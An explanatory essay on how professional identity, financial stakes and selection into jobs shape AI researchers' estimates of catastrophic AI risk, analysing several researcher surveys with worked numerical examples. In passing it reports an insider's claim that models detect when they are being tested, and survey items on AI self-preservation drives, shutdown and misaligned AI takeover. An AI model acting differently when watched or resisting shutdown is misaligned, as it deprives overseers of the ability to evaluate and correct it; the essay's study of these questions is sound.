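# How professional identity and stakes shape AI researchers' judgments of catastrophic risk

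## What the dispute is, and how a job could shape a risk estimate

AI researchers disagree by a wide margin about catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control. Many give a numerical estimate, informally called their p(doom).

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI range from almost zero to near certainty. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) collects several from well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and left Google in 2023, put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in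 2024, says about 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs an AI company, is not worried. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) acknowledges that AI already does harm but treats human extinction by 2030 as a fantasy.

Some of this spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. Christiano's even odds apply once human-level AI exists, while Marcus is writing about the next four years, so a reader who expects human-level AI in the 2040s could agree with both. Kokotajlo and LeCun are much harder to reconcile. Each camp can also explain the other's number by what the other side has to gain, without relying on any fact about AI.

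### Who gains from which belief

A person's stakes are what they gain or lose if people accept a belief about the risk. These stakes include pay, equity, funding, career, reputation and moral self-image.

Critics charge that AI developers have personal reasons to underestimate catastrophic risk. An engineer at an AI company may hold shares worth many times a year's salary. If legislators came to believe that the next models had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, they would probably restrict or halt training, and the shares would fall. Self-image is another reason to favor low estimates, since few people want to think that their daily work endangers their children.

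Critics of AI safety organisations argue that safety researchers also have a stake in their risk estimates. Donors who fear extinction fund much of the safety work. A researcher who concluded that the risk was one in a million would be arguing for closing their own employer, and would lose their salary, audience and the value of years of specialised reading.

These stakes differ in size. Equity in a successful AI company can make its holder very rich, which a nonprofit salary will not, and a safety researcher with a background in machine learning could often earn more by building models. This weakens the accusation that safety researchers are motivated by money. It does less to weaken the accusation that they are protecting their standing, because a prominent advocate of slowing AI down could hardly join a developer without losing the respect of colleagues. Both camps have a professional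 identity to protect, which is the part of a person's self-image and social standing that comes from belonging to an occupation or research community.

Climate scientists have faced the same accusation. The sociologist Steven Yearley (2009) records in *Sociology and Climate Change after Kyoto* that critics claimed the field had vested interests, arguing that its funding depended on the severity of the harms it warned about.

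Other critics accuse AI companies of profiting from the warnings. Alexander, who rejects the accusation, separates three versions of it. The first is that the warnings are hype, since they imply that an AI able to kill everyone must also be able to run a customer's business. The second is that they are a distraction, because coverage of extinction takes newspaper space from problems such as plagiarism and water use. The third, which he says is the most popular, is that companies use the warnings for regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation for their own benefit. If AI is dangerous, governments may trust only a few large, well-connected firms to make it and shut out their rivals.

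Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, gives the mildest version of the hype story in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He allows that the danger may be real, but argues that talk of extinction helps to sell an extremely expensive technology to investors and the public, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour takes a harder line in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reading the warnings as a claim by insiders that their own work is maximally important and deserves unprecedented investment. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed. Serazio's version is the hardest to refute, because even a wholly sincere warning could help sales.

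Alexander's reply rests mainly on two observations. First, he argues that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as the companies' own staff. Second, the company leaders who now give warnings gave them before they had companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was debating the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. This is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei invented the fear to raise a share price, but people who already thought AI would be immensely powerful may still have been the most likely to found AI companies. The first observation also has a gap, because Christiano and Kokotajlo gave up their posts at OpenAI but then founded nonprofits concerned with the danger, so they still have other professional stakes.

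Another difficulty for the sales-pitch theory is that many people who could have used the pitch chose not to. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia all played down the danger in 2023 or 2024, though their companies stood to gain as much as any from enthusiasm about AI.

A resignation in September 2026 shows how freely people can assign motives. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public post saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been there four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told her that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Critics can say that his warning protects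 those shares if they think alarm sells AI, or that it endangers them if they think alarm brings regulation. Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply could be candour, advertising, or the natural view of someone whose team exists because the risk does. An explanation is weak if it would fit the opposite statement equally well, and a better one has to say what we should expect to observe from each kind of influence.

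### Four routes from job to estimate

People in different jobs could come to give different estimates by at least four routes.

Selection can make jobs and beliefs correlate even if the jobs changed no one's mind. It happens when people choose jobs that fit beliefs they already hold, when employers hire applicants who share the organisation's outlook, and when employees leave after they stop sharing it.

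A job can shape a risk estimate through learning, by exposing people to evidence that others do not see. Coxon told Mills that models that can detect when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An engineer who spends the week fixing a product that fails at simple tasks sees different evidence. Both may draw sensible conclusions, but from unrepresentative samples.

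Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when the goal is to keep one's standing in a group that believes the conclusion. Because people usually don't notice they are doing it, their sincerity is not evidence against it. Financial sacrifice is only partial evidence against it, since people will give up a lot of money to keep thinking well of themselves.

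Strategic reporting means giving an estimate that differs from one's real belief because of how others will use or see the answer. An employee may give a lower number in front of the company's lawyers, and a campaigner may give a higher one in front of a journalist. The distortion can also go in the opposite direction from the one a person's job would suggest. For example, a safety researcher who privately believes 70% may say 20% to avoid sounding like a crank.

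The routes lead to different expectations about four things that researchers can observe.

| Route | New recruits | People who change jobs | Anonymous answers | Response to arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Differ from their peers before the first day | Change their estimate first and move afterwards | Match public answers | Weigh a good argument much as others do |
| Learning | Start near their peers and drift as they see more | Keep the old estimate until new evidence arrives | Match public answers | Come closer once both sides see the same evidence |
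| Motivated reasoning | Start near their peers and drift even without new evidence | Drift towards the view that suits the new job | Mostly match public answers | Find fault faster with unwelcome arguments |
| Strategic reporting | Change what they say on joining and keep their private view | Speak differently once the old employer has no hold on them | Differ from public answers | May move in private while holding the line in public |

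Learning and motivated reasoning are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart, since both make a person's risk estimate drift after they take the job. Timing can help, because someone whose estimate falls in the week after signing a contract has had little time to learn anything. It also helps to show outsiders the evidence that insiders saw. If the outsiders' estimates change as much as the insiders' did, learning is enough to explain the change.

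Anonymity helps distinguish strategic reporting from the other routes, but it is less useful for telling those other routes apart. People who have talked themselves into a belief will report it on an anonymous form too. The test also requires respondents to trust that their answers are anonymous, and an employee in a small team may reasonably suspect that a job title and a country are enough to identify them.

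Departures can lower the average risk estimate at a company even if no one changes their mind. Suppose a company hires 100 people, of whom 20 put the risk at 40% and 80 put it at 2%, for a mean of 9.6%. If ten of the worried employees resign within a year and everyone else keeps their original estimate, the mean among the remaining 90 is about 6.2%. An observer who compares new staff with experienced staff would see lower estimates among the experienced staff and might suspect motivated reasoning.

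A single survey that compares employers cannot show why researchers in different jobs judge risk differently. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. People who were less worried may have chosen to work in firms, or researchers may have seen reassuring things once they worked there. They may also have adopted a comfortable opinion, or given the answer their employers would like. Distinguishing these explanations requires surveying the same people repeatedly or running an experiment.

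A reliable risk estimate also requires a sound method of obtaining it. Elicitation is the procedure for drawing out people's judgments and combining them, and changing the procedure can change the result even if no one's beliefs have changed. Non-response bias is the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. If worried researchers are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI risk, the sample will be more worried than the field.

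Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives many separate events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen. Overconfidence is being surer than one's record warrants. For example, the ranges that an overconfident person calls 90% certain contain the true value far less than 90% of the time. People with no stake in a question can also be overconfident about it, so an extreme estimate on either side is not by itself a sign of self-interest. Nobody can build up a record of predicting extinction, so researchers have to check calibration on smaller and nearer questions.

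### How selection alone can produce a large gap

Selection gets less attention than money in the public dispute, but it can produce a large difference in risk estimates between people in different jobs, even if no one is biased. Suppose 1,000 machine learning graduates have not yet started work. Of these, 500 put catastrophic risk at 2%, 300 put it at 10% and 200 put it at 40%. The more worried graduates are, the more attractive they find jobs at safety organisations.

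| Estimate of risk | Graduates | Share who join a safety organisation | Number who join | Number who work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 1% | 5 | 495 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 15 | 285 |
| 40% | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 920 |

Of the 80 who join, 60 hold the 40% estimate, so their median is 40%. Their mean is (5 × 2 + 15 × 10 + 60 × 40) ÷ 80 = 32%. Of the 920 others, 495 hold the 2% estimate, so their median is 2%. Their mean is (495 × 2 + 285 × 10 + 140 × 40) ÷ 920, or about 10%. A journalist who compared the medians could report that safety researchers think catastrophe is twenty times as likely as their former classmates do. But no one has changed their mind, so a survey of the same people on graduation day, sorted by the jobs they later took, would have shown the same gap.

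The ratio depends heavily on the choice of average. It is twenty to one for the medians and about three to one for the means, because a median jumps when the middle person falls into a different group. Of the 200 most worried graduates in this example, 140 work outside safety, so the common inference that a person with a high estimate probably works in safety would be wrong here.

The same selection can work in the opposite direction at AI developers. If graduates who put the risk at 40% refuse jobs at AI companies and those who put it at 2% accept them gladly, the companies will fill with unworried staff even before share options can influence anyone's estimate. Selection can also strengthen the other routes. When sixty people who share an estimate work in one building, they hear arguments for it daily and objections less often, and disagreeing becomes socially harder.

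The graduates' first opinions might reflect careful reading or a charismatic lecturer. Selection explains why the two workplaces differ, but not where those opinions came from or which workplace's views are closer to the truth.

### The certainty trough

Distance from the technical work may also affect judgment, whatever a person's stakes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that the makers of a technology have a good deal of uncertainty about it, while committed users, who rely on it and believe in it but did not build it, have much less. Uncertainty rises again among people further away who have no attachment to the technology. The trough is the dip in the middle when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the makers.

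In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, the sociologist says that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that science looks more decisively perfect, or decisively wrong, to people further away from it. His reason is that much experimental skill is tacit, so nobody can write it down in full. A scientist who hears that a replication has failed therefore can't tell whether the original finding was wrong without knowing whether the second team did the work properly, which is also open to argument. People far from the laboratory don't see this difficulty.

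Collins's "or wrong" lets the trough cover both camps in the AI dispute. A product manager who has staked a business on a model and a campaigner who has read every scenario of AI takeover may both be more certain than the person who trained the model. The trough concerns how certain people are, not whether the makers are optimistic or pessimistic about risk. If it holds for AI, the estimates closest to 0% and 100% should come mostly from people one step removed from the technical work, with the makers' estimates spread over the middle.

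O'Donovan and colleagues apply the idea to AI directly. They argue that because those closest to a technology are less certain than those one stage removed, readers should be sceptical of assessors who have political or financial stakes. That inference needs an extra premise, because being close to a technology is different from having a stake in it, and in AI the two would often affect confidence in opposite ways. The people who train the largest models are the closest to the technology and have some of the largest financial stakes in it. Their closeness should make them hesitant on MacKenzie's account, but their shares should make them confident on the self-interest account.

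The same authors conclude from their survey of 4,260 AI researchers that "distance lends enchantment" in AI. But they report a wide variety of worries across the field, with none dominant, and variety between people is different from uncertainty within a person. If half the researchers in a room were sure of doom and the other half were sure of safety, their views would vary as much as possible, yet none of them would be uncertain. Testing the trough would require asking researchers at different distances how sure they are of their own estimates.

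Makers' doubts about their technology deserve attention, but they don't guarantee that the makers know where its faults lie. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers for a study published in 2005, found the certainty trough too simple for their field. Many people both build and use climate models, and building takes place at several sites, so the line between maker and user was often unclear. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings. Makers and users are similarly hard to separate in AI, where engineers now use models to train new ones, and outside testers may know more than those engineers about some of a model's behaviour.

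### Motive, truth and testimony

Even if someone proved that a researcher would never have reached a p(doom) of 60% without a salary that depends on it, the estimate might still be right. Concluding that a belief is false because of how a person came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. The danger from an AI system depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do and what safeguards surround it, not on anyone's salary. The same holds for the engineer whose 1% estimate suits a shareholding. Similarly, Yearley describes climate projections as socially constructed in several specific ways, but adds that this does not make them fictions.

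A researcher's motives matter more when listeners can't check the reasoning behind a risk estimate. If the researcher gives an argument with steps and evidence that listeners can check, they can ignore who made it. But most p(doom) figures reach the public as testimony, without such an argument, so listeners have to judge them mainly by the speaker's reliability.

How much a speaker's motive should count against their testimony depends on whether they would have said the same thing anyway. Under the usual rule for revising a probability, a listener multiplies the prior odds that a danger is serious by the ratio of how likely the statement is if the danger is serious to how likely it is if the danger is minor. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being serious, which is odds of one to four. An assessor with no stake calls 80% of serious dangers serious, and 20% of minor ones.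 The ratio is four, so hearing "serious" should move the listener to even odds, or 50%.

An assessor whose job depends on alarm might call serious dangers serious 98% of the time and minor ones serious 80% of the time. The ratio of those rates falls to about 1.2, so hearing "serious" raises the listener's estimate only to about 23%. The warning is much weaker evidence of danger, but it is still not evidence of safety. If this assessor says "minor", the listener's estimate should drop to about 2%, compared with 6% when the assessor with no stake says it.

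The opposite is true of a developer whose job depends on reassurance. With the same figures reversed, a listener who starts at 20% drops only to about 17% when the developer says "minor", but rises to about 71% when the developer says "serious". This is why people give so much weight to insiders who speak against their employers. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, although Alexander notes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

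The calculation works only if the listener knows whether the speaker gains by warning of risk or by playing it down. If alarm helps sell AI, an employee's warning is not a statement against interest, and the jump to 71% is unwarranted. Someone who gives up money may also gain something else, such as reputation or a clear conscience. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 115 million views. This doesn't show that he wanted the attention, but a listener who counts a developer's prestige as a stake has to count a whistleblower's too.

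Testimony also deserves more trust on some subjects than on others. Marcus distinguishes what Coxon is in a position to speak to from what lies outside his expertise. He thinks Coxon's fear of extinction within five years is misplaced, but he values Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, because Coxon worked at the two companies for about three years in all. A speaker's motive does the most harm when listeners have no other way to check the claim, as when a forecast rests on a private impression of an unreleased model.

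Checking an argument does not fully protect a listener from the speaker's motives. A speaker with a motive can make only sound points and leave out those that count against the conclusion, so a listener who has verified every step may still have heard only one side. The remedy is to look for the missing points, usually from someone with the opposite stake.

Even when motives don't bias anyone's estimate, agreement among colleagues should count for less than the number who agree suggests. In the graduate example, three-quarters of the safety staff hold the 40% estimate, compared with one-fifth of the whole class. Someone who treated their agreement as 60 independent confirmations would be mistaking the way graduates sorted into jobs for evidence about AI.

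## What surveys of AI researchers show by employer, specialism and exposure

Surveys have found little sign that AI researchers in industry give lower estimates of catastrophic risk than researchers at universities. We would expect lower estimates from industry if pay and shares reduced them. The surveys show a much wider gap between people who work on AI safety and everyone else, as well as differences by region, gender and beliefs about the future of AI that have no obvious link to pay.

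### Industry and academia

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The survey took place in ChatGPT's first year, so its figures predate the much stronger models that followed.

Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether there was a time limit. The means below come from the preprint of the same title by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

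| Cause and time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so wording or chance must explain why it received the highest median.

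On these extinction questions, the median answer was 5% among researchers in both industry and academia. Everyone was also asked a broader question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Both groups again gave a median of 5% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

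This result counts against the simplest account of how pay affects judgment, which is that financial interest consistently lowers risk estimates. Companies usually pay machine learning researchers far more than universities do, so on that account the typical industry researcher should have given a lower estimate than the typical academic.

The industry group mixes people with very different stakes, so this doesn't refute the account. Someone who forecasts demand for a supermarket chain may have no shares in a company that trains the largest models, and might lose nothing if governments restricted that training. If only a few of the industry respondents worked at frontier companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, their answers could all have been extremely low without moving the median. Industry researchers were also less likely to take part. When Grace and colleagues looked up samples of people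 who had and hadn't answered, people in industry were only 61% as common among those who had as among those who hadn't.

Academics have stakes too. A professor of machine learning may consult for a company, depend on it for computing power, or hope that it will hire the professor's students. Even a professor with no such ties has spent a career on the subject and may not want to believe that it endangers everyone. If academics and industry researchers feel similar pressure, comparing their answers won't reveal it. The effects of an industry job could also cancel out, for example if owning shares makes people less worried while access to unreleased models makes them more worried.

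Comparing medians can also miss a difference between groups. Suppose that of 100 academics, 40 say 1%, 20 say 5% and 40 say 20%, while of 100 industry researchers, 40 say 1%, 20 say 5% and 40 say 10%. Both groups have a median of 5%, but the mean is 9.4% for academics and 5.4% for industry researchers.

Medians can also exaggerate a difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers. On the first question in the table, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control question, 51% did so, and the median was 10%. The second median was twice as high because about four more people in every hundred answered 10% or above. Two groups with medians of 5% and 10% may therefore differ just as little.

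Most of the disagreement lies within sectors, whatever the true gap between them. The standard deviation on the first question, or how far answers typically fall from the mean, was 23 percentage points. If half the sample worked in industry and gave estimates five points lower on average than the other half, employer would account for only about 1% of the variation in answers.

### Hopes differ by employer more than fears do

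Industry researchers gave good outcomes higher probabilities than academics did. On the five-outcome question, their median probability for "extremely good" outcomes was 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics, and for outcomes that are good on balance it was 30%, compared with 25%.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 1,013 AI experts. Among those working for private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 55% of those at colleges and universities. Some of that eight-point gap may come from other differences between the two groups, such as the share of women. Among all the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect. If the share of women were ten points lower in companies than in universities, that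 alone would produce nearly three of the eight points.

The gender gap is more than three times as large as the gap between sectors, and pay doesn't obviously explain it. It also concerns views of AI's effects in general, so women's lower optimism in Pew's survey doesn't imply that they give higher estimates of extinction risk. Grace and colleagues found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

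The June and July 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues separates general attitudes from fear of extinction more clearly. It asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3,718 wrote an answer. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Another 4.0% wrote about keeping AI under control or in line with human values, 2.0% about advanced AI and 1.0% about human disempowerment. Together, these four categories account for at most about 10% of answers. Malicious use by people was the most common worry, at 10.6%.

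Ananya Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same proportion of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk as their top worry. This matches the equal medians in the 2023 survey, although that survey asked for probabilities. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

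Company researchers are more likely to say that the public worries too much, but this need not mean they think extinction is less likely. The statement covers every risk, from lost jobs to faulty products, and is partly a judgment about the public. A company engineer who often hears exaggerated complaints about a product could agree with it and still give the same probability of extinction as a professor.

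Other answers suggest that company researchers do not simply defend their industry. They were more likely than university researchers to name hype (7% to 4%) or jobs (9% to 7%) as their main worry. However, almost none of them mentioned environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers.

A comparison with the public also suggests that working on AI is associated more with higher hopes for it than with lower fears. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 20.6% of the scientists were positive about AI, compared with 4.4% of the public. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. If scientists were denying AI's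 dangers to protect their work, a smaller share of them than of the public should have been in this group.

The 2023 survey found the same combination within individuals: 48% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Researchers may be more comfortable justifying their work by believing it will do a great deal of good than by believing it is safe. If so, their stakes could affect what they are willing to build without affecting their p(doom).

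### Safety researchers and everyone else

The widest gap by occupation is between safety researchers and the rest of the field. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In these statements, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives average ratings for five of the statements.

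| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

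The groups are very small. Field reports that 9.3% of the sample were safety researchers, which would be about ten people out of 111. But the occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people much better, including 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. Every average in the safety column is also a multiple of one seventh, which is consistent with seven people having answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

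Even with seven people, the 1.7-point difference between safety researchers and academics on the first statement is too large to attribute to chance. It is more than three times its standard error (roughly the gap that chance alone would tend to produce). The 0.3-point difference between academics and industry is smaller than its standard error, so it is almost no evidence of a real difference. The industry group was also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, although safety work is thought to threaten its interests.

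People who lead safety organisations also give high estimates. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Occupation cannot explain all of the difference between this 25% and the 5% of October 2023, because the summit question covered all causes of extinction and attendees answered it after more than two further years of rapid progress in AI.

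Selection makes such a gap almost inevitable, because a safety fellowship and a summit on catastrophic risks both attract people who already take the danger seriously, while working in industry requires no particular view of extinction. If selection is the main influence, the gap should be wide where a job depends on believing in the danger and narrow elsewhere, and the surveys show this pattern.

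Motivated reasoning could produce the same gap, though one result from the summit survey is slight evidence against money being the motive. The leaders leaned towards spending less on the danger most closely associated with their field, which is misaligned AI taking over in pursuit of goals its makers didn't intend. However, 73% wanted to spend more on the danger of people using AI to seize power, so the money would have stayed among people concerned with catastrophic risk.

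The leaders also disagreed strongly with one another. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The lowest estimate matched the median among AI researchers in 2023. Working on safety may explain why almost all the leaders' estimates were above that median, but it cannot explain why they differed so widely.

### Whether sceptics have met the arguments

Field explains the gap differently, suggesting that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Survey respondents reported how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation.

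Only 21% of respondents knew the term fairly well or well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all. That share was at least 37%, since everyone outside the 63% knew at least a little about it.

People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means the two answers shared about 5% of their variation. The safety researchers could have produced nearly all of this correlation. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.15, with an overall standard deviation of 1.3. Given how differently the two groups rated the statement about overstated risks, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.22, even if familiarity made no difference among the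 other respondents.

Knowing a field's vocabulary is also a poor measure of knowing its arguments. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, which is a large part of what the term means.

A sceptic could also say that Field's safety researchers worry out of ignorance, since they knew less than the other groups about some standard machine learning tools, such as Markov random fields. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked similarly attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

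Grace and colleagues asked a larger group how much thought they had given to the subject. The median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among people who had thought about it a lot or a great deal, and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. This difference is in the same direction as Field's finding, but Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned.

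Both the preprint and the journal version of the same paper include a more dramatic comparison, which readers should treat with caution. It concerns the probabilities people gave to the best and worst outcomes on the five-outcome question.

| Share giving the outcome more than 10%, as printed | Little or very little thought (621 people) | A lot or a great deal of thought (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
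| Extremely good | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 71% |

These figures conflict with the medians that the paper gives elsewhere. They imply that the people who had thought most about advanced AI were twice as likely as others to put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, and much less likely to do so for extremely good outcomes. But this group's median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, so at least half answered 5% or less, and 71% can't have answered more than 10%. Their median for extremely good outcomes was 15%, so at least half answered 15% or more, and the share above 10% can't be as low as 41%.

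The total for the whole sample also conflicts with the printed figures. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question, 38%, or about 1,030, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. According to the table, that included about 790 of those who had thought a lot about the subject and 210 of those who had thought little about it. That would leave only about 30 (3%) of the remaining 970 respondents, who had thought a moderate amount about the subject and whose percentage should fall between those of the other two groups.

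The numbers are consistent if 71% and 41% were swapped. In that case, 41% of heavy thinkers and 34% of light thinkers would have given extremely bad outcomes a substantial chance, and the share among the remaining respondents works out at 37%. For extremely good outcomes, the shares would be 71% of heavy thinkers and 68% of light thinkers. The table's "more than 10%" would also have to mean "10% or more", because the light thinkers' median for extremely good outcomes was exactly 10%.

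The swap is an inference from the published figures. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymised answers, and checking them could settle the question. If the inference is right, people who have thought more about advanced AI are slightly more likely to expect disaster and no less likely to expect extremely good results.

Field also ran a small experiment on whether reading the arguments changes people's minds. Each participant read one of four short passages, randomly assigned, and rated the nine statements before and after. Three passages warned about dangerous technology and came from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction or AGI.

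Concern rose slightly after the reading, but which passage participants read made no clear difference. If unfamiliarity were the whole reason for scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern more than the magazine article did. But only 87 participants got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Reading an extract for a few minutes is also a poor test of what weeks of reading would do.

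Some participants had reasons for remaining unconvinced. Two of the written comments that Field reproduces object to extending a trend line and treating the result as a forecast. These participants disagreed with an argument they understood. Their objection might be motivated reasoning, but showing this would require evidence that they accept equally weak extrapolations when they like the conclusion.

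Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains only a modest part of the gap between safety specialists and other researchers. In 2023, people outside safety who had thought hard about the subject gave a median estimate of 9%, much closer to the 5% from those who had thought little about it than to the safety leaders' 25%. If exposure to the arguments explained the gap, the 9% figure should have been close to 25%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in date and wording, and people who have thought hard about the subject haven't necessarily read the best work on it.

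Selection explains these results more easily, because people who find the danger plausible think and read more about it, learn the vocabulary, and sometimes take a job in the field.

### Region, seniority and beliefs about AGI

Where researchers studied appears to matter more than whether they work in industry. In the 2023 survey, people who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. But on the five-outcome question, the Asian group gave extremely bad outcomes the same median as everyone else, 5%. The gap on the extinction questions may therefore be a small difference exaggerated by rounding.

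If the regional difference is real, pay is unlikely to explain it, since each region has both academics and company staff. Expectations about timing are a more plausible explanation. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did, and people who expect powerful AI sooner might reasonably think there is less time to make it safe.

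Seniority makes a modest difference. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field and 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The self-image of people with long careers in AI may depend more on the field, which would explain the drop. They have also lived through failed predictions of human-level AI, which could make them sceptical regardless of self-image. The drop is small, which suggests that neither effect is strong, at least among the senior people who took part.

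Beliefs about AGI divide researchers more clearly. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of their respondents thought AGI was inevitable. About 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or the control of AI, compared with 1% of those who didn't believe in AGI. Another 2% worried most about hype, compared with 10% of the non-believers. In Field's survey, safety researchers were much more likely than academics or people in industry to agree that existing methods can produce AGI.

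Some of the disagreement about danger is really about what the technology will be able to do. A researcher who expects current methods to stall can accept every argument about the dangers of superhuman AI and still give a low estimate of catastrophic risk this century. Progress since 2023 is direct evidence about whether those methods will stall, so it should have changed such a researcher's estimate more than any argument about motives could.

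Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about losing control of AI, and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The belief makes a developer's product more valuable and a safety researcher's work more urgent, so their stakes could lead both groups to hold it even while they disagree about the danger.

### Patterns to be explained

| Pattern | Figures | What an explanation has to account for |
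|---|---|---|
| Industry and academia agree on extinction | Medians of 5% in both (Grace and colleagues); similar shares name it as their top worry (Karanam) | Any effect of pay must be small, confined to a few companies, or present in both sectors |
| Industry is more hopeful | 63% expect a positive effect, against 55% in universities (Pew Research Center); firms' researchers more often say the public worries too much (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Employer goes with expected benefits more than with expected catastrophe |
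| Safety specialists are far more worried | Agreement that risks are overstated averages 1.57, against 3.27 in academia and 3.57 in industry (Field); safety leaders' median is 25% | Selection predicts the gap, but so do learning and motivated reasoning |
| More exposure goes with somewhat more worry | Medians of 9% and 5% for much and little thought (Grace and colleagues); correlation of −0.23 between knowing a key term and calling risks overstated (Field) | Worry may lead to reading, or reading to worry |
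| Study in Asia goes with higher estimates | Medians of 10% and 5% on the extinction questions, but 5% everywhere on the five-outcome question (Grace and colleagues) | The gap depends on the question and doesn't follow employer |
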